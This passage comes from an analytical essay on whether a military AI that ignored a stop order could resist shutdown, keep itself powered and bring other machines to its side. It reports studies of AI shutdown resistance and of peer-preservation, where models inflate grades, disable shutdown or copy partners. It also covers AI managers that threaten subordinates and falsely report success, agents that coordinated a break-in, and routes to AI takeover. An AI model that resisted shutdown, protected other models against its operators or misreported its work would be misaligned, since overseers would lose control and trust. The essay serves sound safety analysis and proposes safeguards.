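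In these examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could reason in the same way, behave well for as long as it thought it was in training, and so keep those goals until it was in use. It would then pass every test that it recognised as a test, including tests of whether it obeyed stop orders. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of reward-seeking during training, and they urge developers who find it to say so publicly. They do not report that GLM-5.3 resisted shutdown, but their finding affects how far anyone can trust a good test result from a model that reasons like this.

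### An experiment that would separate the explanations

No study so far has varied all the suspected causes of resistance in one setting. The parts of such a study already exist, and a military version would need only a simulated headquarters, not weapons.

| Explanation | Change to the test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Put stop orders above all other instructions | Resistance disappears |
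| Unfinished work | Send the order after the mission is complete | Resistance disappears |
| Doubt about authority | Show the model a valid signature check with the order | Resistance disappears |
| Role-play | Take the drama and the assigned character out of the prompt | Resistance falls |
| Awareness of a test | Replay recorded staff work instead of an invented scenario | Resistance changes, in either direction |
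| A goal of survival | Threaten a different program with deletion | Resistance falls |

Testers would combine these changes at random. The most informative runs would have clear instructions, a finished mission, a verified order and an ordinary-looking setting. If a model still resisted its own deletion in those runs, but not the deletion of another program, the most likely explanation would be a goal of survival. Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest comparing cases where interference could change the outcome with cases where it could not. A model trying to survive has a reason to interfere only in the former.

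The testers would have to settle this design before looking for resistance. Järviniemi and colleagues at first found almost no misbehaviour and had to adjust their scenarios until some appeared, which they say is common in this field. If researchers adjust a scenario that contains a threat until a model misbehaves, and then remove the threat, the rate of misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat didn't cause it, because they picked an unusually bad case to begin with. Järviniemi's team reduced this problem by testing each adjustment on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

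The experiment would also have to be large, because reliably distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 2,300 independent runs on each side of the comparison. And it would need a model known to have the motive being tested for. Biyani and colleagues propose running their tests on models trained to be misaligned. If a model trained to have survival as a goal did as well as the others, the test could not detect that goal, and a pass by an army's own model would be very weak evidence that the model lacked it.

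## Whether it could keep itself powered

In all of these experiments, someone other than the AI supplied the electricity. A military AI that ignored a stop order would need energy for its robots and the computers that direct them, as well as labour and spare parts to keep both working. These run out at very different speeds. A small drone can't stay in the air for more than an hour without a fresh battery, while the chips in a server can last for years.

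### Drones and bases

Skydio (2024) lists a maximum flight time of 40 minutes for its X10D, a two-kilogram military quadcopter, or 35 minutes if it hovers. Drones that burn fuel can fly much longer. The MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, can stay up for 27 hours, or 34 in its extended-range version, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*.

Supplying enough energy for small drones is easier than changing their batteries. If each battery held 0.15 kilowatt-hours and lasted 40 minutes, keeping all sixty drones of the running case in the air would take about 13.5 kilowatts, which a generator on a trailer could supply. But each drone would need 36 fresh batteries a day, so all sixty would need 2,160, or one every 40 seconds. Automatic docks can recharge drones without a person, but the drones then spend part of each day on the ground, and somebody still has to free a jammed dock.

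The computers behind the drones usually depend on a civilian grid. In the United States, 98% of the military's electricity comes from outside its bases, according to a Pentagon official's testimony at a hearing summarised by the Center for Climate & Security (2026). *The Hidden Security Challenge* (Santos, 2026), based on a literature review and 26 interviews, found that staff seldom check backup power and that missions often have no working backup generation. *Electricity demand is rising* (Dockery, Rickerson and Bazilian, 2026) reports that twelve of Texas's fifteen bases lost power for several days when a winter storm forced rolling blackouts in February 2021. But when a typhoon cut power to nearly all of Guam in 2023, Andersen Air Force Base kept its resupply and evacuation flights going on its own generators and fuel.

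The American standard is to last fourteen days without the grid. Energy-Storage.news' *Mission-critical* dates this standard to 2017 and says each critical building usually has its own generator. A 2025 budget document, the Department of War's *Energy Resilience and Conservation Investment Program*, gives an example of what lasting fourteen days requires. A reserve centre in Mountain View, California, which has no generation of its own, would get 800 kilowatts of diesel generators, a 10,000-gallon tank, 750 kilowatts of solar panels and a battery for $20.6 million.

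A diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres of fuel per kilowatt-hour. The tank holds about 38,000 litres, which would last a week with the generators at full output. The fuel would last the required fourteen days only if the generators averaged about half their capacity and solar power supplied the rest.

A second American requirement is that power for critical missions be available 99.9% of the time by the end of fiscal 2030. A base could meet this target and still lose power on the first day of a long outage. The Mountain View centre loses power for about eight hours in an average year, which amounts to 99.9% availability even without generators.

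### A hundred megawatts or ten kilowatts

A large AI data centre is much harder to keep running on stored fuel. At 100 megawatts it uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, so on diesel it would burn about 650,000 litres. That is twenty road tankers of 32,000 litres each, or one every 70 minutes. Storing fourteen days' supply would take a tank farm holding about nine million litres. Backup power on this scale therefore depends on constant deliveries, which require drivers, a depot and a refinery.

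A single server with eight AI chips draws about 10 kilowatts, or 240 kilowatt-hours a day. Solar panels rated at 67 kilowatts, covering about 330 square metres of ground, would supply that if they averaged 15% of their rated output over the year. Batteries holding 720 kilowatt-hours would run the server for three days without sun. In a northern winter, it would need several times as many panels. A diesel generator would burn 65 litres a day to power the server, so the Mountain View tank could run it for about nineteen months, although untreated fuel would probably spoil first.

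| Once supply stops | Approximate endurance | Source or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Small quadcopter | 40 minutes' flight | Skydio |
| MQ-9 Reaper | 27 to 34 hours | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| 100-megawatt data centre | 3 days | Two million litres of diesel in store |
| Planned Mountain View generators | 7 days at full output, 14 at about half | The planned tank, without solar |
| One 10-kilowatt server | 19 months | The same tank, if the fuel keeps |

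Whether the system could keep itself powered therefore depends on how much computing it needs. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ calculations per second and draws a kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, it can run ten of Karnofsky's several hundred million copies. At that rate, 300 million copies would draw 30 gigawatts, about the output of thirty large nuclear reactors. Nobody could hide that much power use or supply it with fuel from tankers. Directing three lead nodes would take much less computing, and a few servers might be enough if the model fits on them.

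Small models can also act without the large one. The Skydio X10D drone's AI functions need no internet connection, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. Shephard Media's *Skydio launches AI-powered X10D small reconnaissance UAV* reports that the drone can follow a person and build maps on board. If the data centre lost power, such a drone could finish its task and perhaps repeat it, but it could not work out, for example, that a relief column had taken another road.

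The three lead nodes fall somewhere between the drone and the data centre in their ability to stay powered. With fuel in their trucks, they could run for days after the data centre lost power, but they would be less able to plan or to notice a mistake. It is hard to say whether the people in the village would be better off.

### Pumps, chips and elbows

An AI with a steady supply of electricity would still need working hardware. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term prospects of AI, estimates that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, lasts five to seven years. A 100-megawatt data centre can hold up to 10,000 of the servers described above, containing 80,000 chips. If the chips lasted six years on average, 36 or 37 would fail each day. The data centre could run for a while on the remaining chips, but pumps, fans and power supplies also fail, and one broken cooling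 loop can stop a whole hall.

A single server would lose a chip only about once every nine months. It is easier to maintain and to power, but it has no backup, so a failed fan that technicians would hardly notice in a data centre could stop the AI from running.

At present people do nearly all of this work. In an earlier article for his newsletter Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that few if any robots had the dexterity to fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers. This dependence on people may hardly matter for the first month, because a well-stocked army has spare parts and its technicians will keep working until someone tells them to stop.

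### Who would keep supplying it

The literature describes several ways an AI could secure its power supply. In the simplest, people come to depend on the AI so heavily that they would lose too much by cutting its power, so it has no need to resist. In the economy Karnofsky foresees in his Cold Takes essay, switching AI off would also stop whatever it was doing for people. The operators would keep every physical means of stopping the system but become unwilling to use them, as commanders might in the middle of a battle.

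A utility that cuts off a base at the substation may also black out the neighbouring town if the two share wires. But the law gives the base little protection. Dockery and colleagues found no American rule that requires a utility to restore power to a base before ordinary customers, and only California has long exempted agencies essential to national defence from rotating outages.

A second possibility is that people supply the system because it has persuaded, paid or deceived them. Delivering twenty tankers of fuel a day would take dozens of drivers and depot staff, any of whom might talk, quit or hear about the system in the news, whereas a single server might need one visitor every few months. The operators can try to change these people's minds by warning those the system has deceived, and banks can block its payments to others. In an army, the system might not need to deceive anyone,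 because a standing order for fuel stays in force until an officer cancels it.

Karnofsky also imagines guarded sites, where drones or a friendly government protect the servers. This would take armed force and a large store of fuel. Guards could keep technicians away from a switch, but the operators could block fuel deliveries and wait for the diesel to run out. How long that would take depends on decisions armies are making now for other reasons. Dockery and colleagues report that the US Army must have a small nuclear reactor running on a domestic base by 30 September 2028, and intends to connect such reactors to their bases by private wires that bypass the commercial grid. A reactor that ran for years without new fuel would protect the base's power supply against a blackout or an enemy, but the operators could no longer cut the power by blocking fuel deliveries. They could still ask the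 reactor's crew to shut it down.

If the AI ran at many sites, no single switch could shut it down. This would require a model that runs on small machines, links between them, and owners who either agree or don't notice. Any owner could still turn off the machine in their building, and a thousand 10-kilowatt servers in a thousand buildings would have only a tenth of the computing power of the large data centre. The operators would struggle to find all the machines and could seldom be sure they had found every one.

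People would have the least leverage over an AI with an automated industry. If machines ran the mines, power stations and chip factories, no human supplier could cut it off. But such an industry would also be the hardest to build and the easiest to see. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that a conventional robot industry would be exposed to attack while the AI was still building it. Potapov suggests that a patient system might instead cooperate with people while it built an industry away from Earth, perhaps on Mars, over decades or a century. The chance of a shutdown would fall as the system came to depend less on people, with no fight on Earth. He admits that neither side could easily convince the other to trust its promises in the meantime.

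### Whether harming its maintainers would doom it

AI Impacts uses this dependence to argue against one well-known picture of disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading pessimist about AI, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts argues that if that happened in something like today's society, the AI would probably doom itself too. Power stations would stop, parts would break, and nobody would be left to make new chips, a skill that exists largely in the heads of engineers scattered around the world.

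The essay then answers three objections. The AI might learn to do everything itself, but it could not be confident of that without trying, and people would notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own grid much more easily than one lying about its aims. It might persuade or coerce the people it needed, but it would need all of them, across many countries and firms. It might also not care about its own future, but then it would have less reason to seek power, although AI Impacts concedes that some humans commit murder-suicide.

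One unconvinced reader complained that the essay never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so overlooks partial remedies. The essay also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" means transformative AI). A commenter there pointed out that an AI able to kill everyone in a second must by assumption have secured its independence already. Another thought that it might keep a fraction of humanity at work, find a much simpler way to make chips, or have enough automated industry to give it years to learn how to make repairs.

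In another scenario, the AI starts as one capable model on a chip, with a solar panel off the grid and two remote-controlled robots that collect more chips and panels from empty buildings. A grid failure would not cut off its power, and panels can last for thirty years. But the robots would have to repair each other from the first week, and the plan would work only if no people were left to interfere.

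The commenter who assumes independence is right about the literal picture, but the AI would first have to spend years building that independence in view of people who could still stop it. The most worrying reply for an army concerns a less capable system. Another commenter imagined a "nuclear meltdown rather than nuclear war", in which an AI does great damage without thinking ahead and is later left with no one to maintain it. A model that shelled the road its fuel came by would be making the same mistake on a small scale. It would eventually stop, but only after harming people on the road.

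Depending on its operators for fuel deters a system from resisting only if it plans ahead, and even then not always. The patient agent in Saklakov's model expects about 50 steps' worth of reward from complying and 99 from resisting. The figure for resisting assumes that the agent can run forever afterwards. If each step is a day and the operators respond to resistance by cutting off further fuel, leaving the agent with a fourteen-day supply, resisting is worth only about 13 steps' reward. Resisting becomes the better choice only if the agent can last at least 71 days on its own.

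Once the officers have sent a stop order, complying brings the agent no further reward, while resisting still brings 13, so the same fourteen days of fuel become a reason to resist. Dependence on people discourages a system from planning a break with them, but it gives the system no reason to obey an order that would end it today. The systems in the running case and in most of the shutdown experiments face that kind of order.

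### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

Forecasts of how long machines will need people differ widely. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, counts AIs as self-sufficient if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would have to maintain the power supply, repair and replace the hardware, and in time mine quartz, make chips and build new power stations. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. The AIs would have to be doing these jobs, not just able to do them, since an AI that could run a power station still depends on people while they run it. She expects companies to hand over the jobs within a couple of years of AI being able to do them.

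Lee disagreed with Cotra, and the magazine Asterisk brought them together for a debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee gives less than a 10% chance that AI will stop needing humans within twenty years, a median of fifty years, and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. His intuition comes from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well and seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has since grown a good deal, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and he can't say exactly why.

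Their first disagreement is about whether humanoid robots are limited mainly by their software or also by their bodies. Factories already make these robots, and Cotra suspects they are of little use mainly because the software controlling them isn't good enough. If so, better AI would make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the bodies fall short too, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object with just enough force, whereas dancing and other feats that make good videos are comparatively easy for a machine.

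He gives even more weight to repair. A human body can work for decades, but a robot won't pay for itself if its elbow motor fails after a week and it has to go back to the factory. He expects companies to keep buying simpler machines that do 95 to 99% of a job and hiring a person for the rest, perhaps to carry a box of parts to the robot or fix it when it breaks.

The production figures partly support both positions. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Cotra asked whether production could be expected to double every year once people agreed that the robots were good enough. Doubling every year from 16,000 would bring total production to about 33 million by the end of 2035. That is in the range of the "tens of millions" of people she guesses it takes to sustain today's AI population, so the arithmetic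 does not rule out her ten-year timeline.

But the calculation counts every robot as a full worker that never wears out. The number in service can't exceed yearly output multiplied by working life for long. Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027. At 3 million a year, the workforce would level off at 30 million if robots lasted ten years, but at 6 million if they lasted two. The durability of parts such as Lee's elbow motor could therefore matter as much as the number of factories.

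Giving robots better hands would also reduce the number that could be built. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current world output would cover at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. That estimate assumes fairly simple hands, and more dexterous ones could triple the number of reducers in each robot. But Denain and Rivière expect supply to grow, and they point out that robots with simple grippers have sometimes done precise work with the help of clever software.

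Lee's other obstacle is tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating such jobs is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first, and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that automating these jobs would be so profitable, since he suspects that factories have already automated their routine tasks. Cotra answers that demand for chips is outpacing the capacity to make them, so anyone who could multiply the factories would make a fortune.

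Her reply is convincing for chip factories but less so for the thousands of industries that supply them, some of which have little money to spend on robots. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to work in those industries too, much as language models learned coding and essay writing at the same time. She also thinks it possible that a superintelligent system could do without humanoids by developing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks that might take decades even for a very clever AI.

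### People with earpieces

Cotra and Lee disagree less about a weaker milestone, which Cotra describes as an AI population that depends on people for unskilled physical work. The people would wear cameras on their heads and take directions from the AI through earpieces. Lee agrees that this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

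Cotra and Lee differ on how many people it would take. Cotra thinks a few thousand might do, alongside millions of robots. Lee says many more, because the last 1% of each job is spread around the world. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be at that mine. Cotra observes that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to sustain a takeover. While it stays in the tens of millions, an AI that has openly turned on humanity needs far more people to cooperate than it could plausibly threaten or pay.

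An army is a difficult case for Lee's hope because soldiers already wear headsets and follow instructions whose purpose they may not know. If the directing model also wrote the maintenance schedule, a mechanic could spend a week keeping the drones flying over the village without learning that headquarters had tried to stop them, though the mechanic could stop working once told.

A later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, divides the loss of this leverage into stages. AI production reaches "adequacy" when machines can barely sustain it without people. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow it more than removing the people, and at "supremacy", removing the people would speed it up. By then, she writes, every country would be "wholly reliant on its entirely-automated military", and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to. Human labour would still give people leverage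 at adequacy, because a system that lost it would survive but could do very little. Nobody would know exactly when production had passed adequacy, since no company would hand over the work while machines could only just manage it.

### What would change their minds

Cotra would want to know how quickly robot hands are improving and whether anyone could build a great one for $100 million. If nobody could, the obstacle would be a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of profit. She would expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, or if automation failed to take over more of the work behind AI, from chip factories to power stations.

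Lee is watching the number of humanoids, their cost and how easily people can repair them. A rapid rise in sales would persuade him that he was wrong even if their hands stayed clumsy, because people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people remained essential. Cotra is less concerned with the shape of the robot, so a boom in specialised machines might make each more confident in their own view.

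AI Impacts' argument would weaken if a data centre and its power supply ran for a year with no one going inside, and would fail if robots then replaced the worn-out parts with ones made by other robots. Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain of production behind AI and count the people it still needs, then repeat the count as the number falls. An army could run a smaller test in a few weeks by keeping its technicians out of one data centre during an exercise and recording what stopped first.

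## Whether it could bring other machines to its side

The directing model in the running case starts with seventy-five vehicles that the army has put under its command, sixty drones and fifteen ground robots. These would be enough for the first hours, but it would need more to keep going for a month, even with plenty of fuel and working servers. It might get help from copies of the same model or from other AI agents, break into machines that belong to somebody else, or persuade people to hand them over.

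### Machines that already obey it

In an example from Torges, the order "Take and hold this island" passes down the chain of command until it becomes instructions to steer one ship to one set of coordinates. The sailor at the wheel doesn't need to know the plan. A corrupted order would travel down in the same way. Human subordinates might question or refuse it, but an artificial subordinate that always obeys would turn it into detailed instructions as efficiently as it would a sound order.

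Suppose an army has 1,000 drones. If 100 human leaders direct ten drones each, an enemy who bribes or deceives one leader gains control of 1% of the force. If four lead nodes direct 250 drones each, corrupting one node gives the enemy 25%.

Having fewer leaders makes a large loss more likely without raising the average loss. If every leader, human or machine, has a 1% chance of turning against the army, the army loses ten drones on average either way. But with four nodes, it has about a 4% chance of losing at least a quarter of its force at once. With 100 human leaders who act independently, a loss that large would require at least 25 of them to turn at the same time, which would practically never happen.

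The number of leaders matters even more when the bad order comes from above. If each of the 100 leaders has only a 5% chance of ringing headquarters to ask whether an order is right, the chance that at least one rings is over 99%. With four human leaders it falls to about 19%, and with four machines that never ask, it is zero. Real officers are less independent than this calculation assumes, since a unit that sees its neighbours advance will often advance too, but having a hundred people who might object is still a valuable safeguard.

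Torges describes human leaders being replaced from the lowest level up. In the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of drones that do the work of human wingmen. A drone "mothership" goes further by acting as a lead node, for example when suppressing air defences in a sector. Torges sees no reason in principle why armies could not automate each higher level in the same way, until only the human at the top is left.

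Authenticating orders keeps outsiders from commanding the drones, but it gives little protection against the directing model, which is a legitimate sender whose orders would pass every check. Limiting how much of the force one node may command would reduce the damage, and so would allowing lead nodes to refuse some orders, as people can. But the directing model might not accept a refusal. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) tested AI managers whose subordinate, another model, refused to do a task. Anthropic's models neither threatened the subordinate nor falsely claimed success. Every other developer's models escalated to threats, and Grok and Gemini also lied that the task was complete. A directing model that behaved like Grok might therefore threaten a lead node that refused its order and tell headquarters that the order had been carried out.

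### Copies of the same model

Karnofsky's forecast of an AI victory depended on many copies acting together, and armed forces are deploying copies widely. The Pentagon's AI service, GenAI.mil, has reached 1.5 million users (Nichols, 2026, *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*). Claude, which US Central Command used during the war with Iran, is also sold to the public.

Another copy of the AI could help it resist shutdown only if that copy received a message, had a reason to act on it and had some connection to a useful machine. A copy that drafts leave requests in an office may consist of exactly the same numbers as the one directing the drones, but it has different instructions, no radio and no information about the stop order. Separate networks would block the message, and an office assistant without access to command software would lack the connection.

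The more immediate danger is that copies share their faults. If all four lead nodes in the example run the same model, and that model has a 1% chance of turning, the army has a 1% chance of losing all 1,000 drones together. With four unrelated models, each with the same 1% chance, the chance that at least one turns is about 4%, but the chance that all four do is one in a hundred million. A mixed force would lose drones more often, but fewer each time. Torges recommends avoiding a single shared vulnerability for this reason. However, models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their faults are probably less independent than this calculation assumes.

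A large model also could not simply copy itself onto any machine. The Nvidia computer in the Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia was a Jetson Orin, according to *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026). The largest version has 64 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, almost eight times as much. Sending it over a radio link of ten megabits per second would take more than four and a half days. A server in a lead node's truck might hold the model, but a small drone would have to run a much simpler one or take orders over a link that somebody could cut.

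### Protecting another model

Different models might also help one another. One form of such help is peer-preservation, in which one AI model acts to prevent the shutdown of another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) reports this behavior in all eight models tested, though nobody had told the models to protect anything.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes an earlier version of the study, with seven models. The model under test had a job at a fictional company, OpenBrain, either grading a second model's work or managing files on a server that also held the second model. If it did the job faithfully, the company would shut the second model down. It learned how well the two had worked together from documents it came across during the task.

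Some models gave a failing partner a passing grade. Others changed the setting that allowed the shutdown, or copied the partner to another server. Some behaved properly when they appeared to be monitored but protected the partner when they appeared not to be. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials with a partner it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro copied its partner in up to 97% of trials.

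These are the highest rates in the study, each for one model and one kind of behaviour. Every model gave some protection to partners with a record of poor cooperation, but less than it gave to other partners. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task openly instead of scheming. It called the shutdown "unethical" and argued that its partner deserved an appeal. Open refusal would be inconvenient for officers, but they would know about it and could give the job to somebody else.

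The presence of another AI can also change how a model responds to its own shutdown. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* compared models that decided alone with models that knew of a peer. GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1% alone to 43% with a peer, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 2% to 83%. Most shutdown experiments test one model by itself, so an army that relied on those experiments could underestimate the resistance of three lead nodes that work together every day.

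An independent replication of the core experiments later in 2026 covered five of the eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and partner. In most scenarios, the models again protected a partner more when their past relationship had been better. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. Potter's team also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, perhaps because Google had changed the model. The 99.7% figure came from that model, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

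The replication also replaced the AI partner with a human employee who would lose their job over a low score. The four models in this comparison protected the human about as much as the AI. Their behaviour looks more like reluctance to harm any colleague than special loyalty to machines.

Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the original research, told Kahn that her team did not know the cause. They listed possibilities including role-play, patterns from the training text, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve others. The result with human colleagues counts against any explanation that applies only to machines, but it does not show which of the other explanations is correct.

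An army may want one AI to check another, so it has a practical problem whichever is right. If the officers in the running case asked the directing model whether the second lead node had a fault, they might get too favourable an answer. The replication found that in 99% of the transcripts where Kimi K2.5 protected a partner, its written reasoning included an acknowledgement that the action conflicted with its instructions, along with a justification for it.

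Still, inflating a grade is far from joining a revolt. A model that inflates a grade uses access it already has, usually in a few steps, and nobody gets hurt. Its partner has not sent a request for help and is not fighting anyone. To join the drones over the village, a lead node would have to accept a message from another machine as true, then act against its own operators for days while they ordered it to stop. It might also have to fire on people, and a reluctance to harm colleagues would then be a reason to refuse. None of the experiment's six scenarios included these steps.

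### Agents that organised themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. They divided the work among themselves, offered one another help and sometimes called themselves a "swarm", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a campaign that an autonomous agent system ran from start to finish. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found no tampering with the public models it hosts.

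This is the best evidence so far that AI agents can cooperate on a large scale, but nearly all of the agents were copies of one model. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attribute about 95% of them to an OpenAI research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. Many also shared a problem, because OpenAI had unintentionally given them tasks they could not complete as instructed. An automated analysis of a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about how the test was scored and 21 were interested in helping peers or the group.

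Helping other agents was a weaker motive, but it did affect behavior. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results might be useful to the others. One agent hesitated to use up its remaining budget but gave in after another pressed it to keep its promise. Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

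The most worrying detail for an army is that one agent could direct another with so little authority. In OpenAI's account, one agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. OpenAI thinks the habit of unauthorised communication began in training that taught agents to work in teams. An army would give its lead nodes similar training, because three trucks that did not coordinate would be of little use in a battle. It would therefore have to train the nodes to reject instructions from machines not authorised to give them, which OpenAI says it is now trying to do with its own agents.

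The agents also did not always cooperate. They ignored requests to pause and spoiled one another's work. After some impersonated others by accident, several began to sign their messages. A few saw what was happening and declined to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset through a system the agents had broken into. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing joined in.

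OpenAI had been running the agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have. In a later test, its ordinary product settings reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. After the incident, OpenAI (2026) deactivated the research model, encrypted it and closed it to researchers. It could do this quickly because the model was an unreleased internal prototype. It would be much harder for an army to shut off the model directing it if a million office workers also used that model.

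### Breaking into other machines

If no other AI would help, a system might try to take control of machines without permission, and an army might even train it to do so. The US Army wants autonomous AI agents that can hack its adversaries, according to documents obtained by Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*. Such agents would know how to break into other people's systems and have a standing reason to do it. Only their instructions would keep them from breaking into their own side's systems.

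Getting into a company's servers is not enough to control an armed vehicle, though. The intruder would also have to reach the vehicle, send it commands it would accept and know how to operate it. Somebody would then have to charge and rearm the vehicle.

| Barrier | What it makes harder | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | Reaching the machine at all | People join networks to save time and may forget to separate them again |
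| Differing hardware and software | Repeating a success on another type of vehicle | Armies buy in bulk, so thousands of vehicles may be identical |
| Authenticated orders | Commanding a vehicle as an outsider | A node with authority over the vehicle passes the check |
| Scarce onboard computing | Running a copy of the AI on the vehicle | The vehicle can still carry out simple orders from elsewhere |

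Combining barriers greatly reduces how many vehicles a break-in can reach. Suppose an army divides 3,000 vehicles evenly among six types and five separate networks. A break-in that works against only one type, on one network, reaches 100 vehicles, or about 3%. If all 3,000 were the same type on a single network, it could reach every one. Variety costs money, since the army has to stock spare parts for six types and train mechanics on each.

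### Winning over people

People control most of these barriers, so the AI's easiest way past them may be to persuade those people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the human experts, who included professional canvassers and world championship debaters. This held even when the experts chose their issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

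Donating to a children's charity is a small, pleasant thing to agree to, whereas a soldier who knowingly gave weapons to a machine that had ignored a stop order would risk prison. These experiments don't measure how often AI could persuade a soldier to do that. But the directing model could make less dramatic requests, such as asking an officer to connect twenty reserve drones because the valley was short of cover, or to wait half an hour before halting the others. Officers get reasonable requests like these from the model every day, and much of what they know about the valley also comes from it.

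Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to how much information it can produce quickly. After coaching, human experts matched an AI that had to reply at human speed and in messages of human length. A headquarters could therefore take the simple precaution of limiting how much the model may write when it asks for more machines or argues against a halt. Officers could also refer such requests to someone outside the conversation.

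### Evidence that would settle how far it could go

Nobody has yet published a test in which one AI system refuses a stop order and asks others to join it. Researchers could run one in a simulated headquarters with no real weapons. They would vary who asked for help: a copy of the same model, a model from another company, or a human officer with no authority over the system being asked. They would also vary what that system stood to lose by helping and whether helping would hurt anyone. The results should include how many systems joined, whether they stayed after their own operators told them to stop, and whether any reported the request to a person.

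If copies got much more help than other models, armies would have a strong reason to use models from several suppliers. If the human officer got just as much help, the problem would be that the machines help whoever asks, and better checks on authority should reduce it. Wijk and colleagues already had transcripts from 1,074 agents running the research model and 122 running GPT-5.6 Sol, all of which had come across the message board. Comparing how readily each group joined the attack would give a first estimate of how well cooperation carries over from one model to another, although the same company trained both.

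An army could measure its exposure without knowing the AI's motives. In an exercise with unarmed vehicles, it could give a test team control of one lead node and count the machines that accepted the team's orders. In the running example, the count should be twenty drones and five robots. A higher count would mean that someone had made a connection the officers did not know about.

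## Safeguards that keep operators able to halt it

A stop order passes through headquarters, the directing model, a lead node and a radio link before it reaches a vehicle's controller and motors. An army can protect every point on this route. Most of these protections are a disadvantage in battle, because making a machine easier for its operators to stop often makes it easier for the enemy to stop too.

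### One officer to stop, two to expand

In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which any of them could have used. He died ten days later. Perez argues that stopping a system is an institutional practice and a button is only one part of it.

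Officers face a harder decision than the riders did, because halting the drones may mean losing the valley. An army can make the decision easier by naming the people on each shift who are authorized to halt the force, and by promising not to punish them if a halt turns out to be unnecessary.

Two-person approval requires two people to agree to an action, which guards against one officer who is mistaken, disloyal or deceived by the model. Suppose each officer would approve a bad request from the model one time in ten. If they judge independently, both will approve it one time in a hundred.

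The same two-person rule would do harm if applied to stopping the machine. If each officer would recognise a malfunction 80% of the time, requiring both to agree cuts the chance of a halt to 64%, while letting either act alone raises it to 96%. Letting either act alone also makes needless halts more common, raising the rate to almost 10% if each officer would halt wrongly 5% of the time. An army should therefore let one person halt the force and require two for anything that extends the machine's power, such as connecting twenty reserve drones.

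A second approval adds a few minutes to decisions as rare as that. Requiring one for every strike would slow the battle or take twice as many officers. A second approval also fails as a safeguard if both officers read the same summary from the model, because they will then tend to make the same mistake.

### Training the model to accept the order

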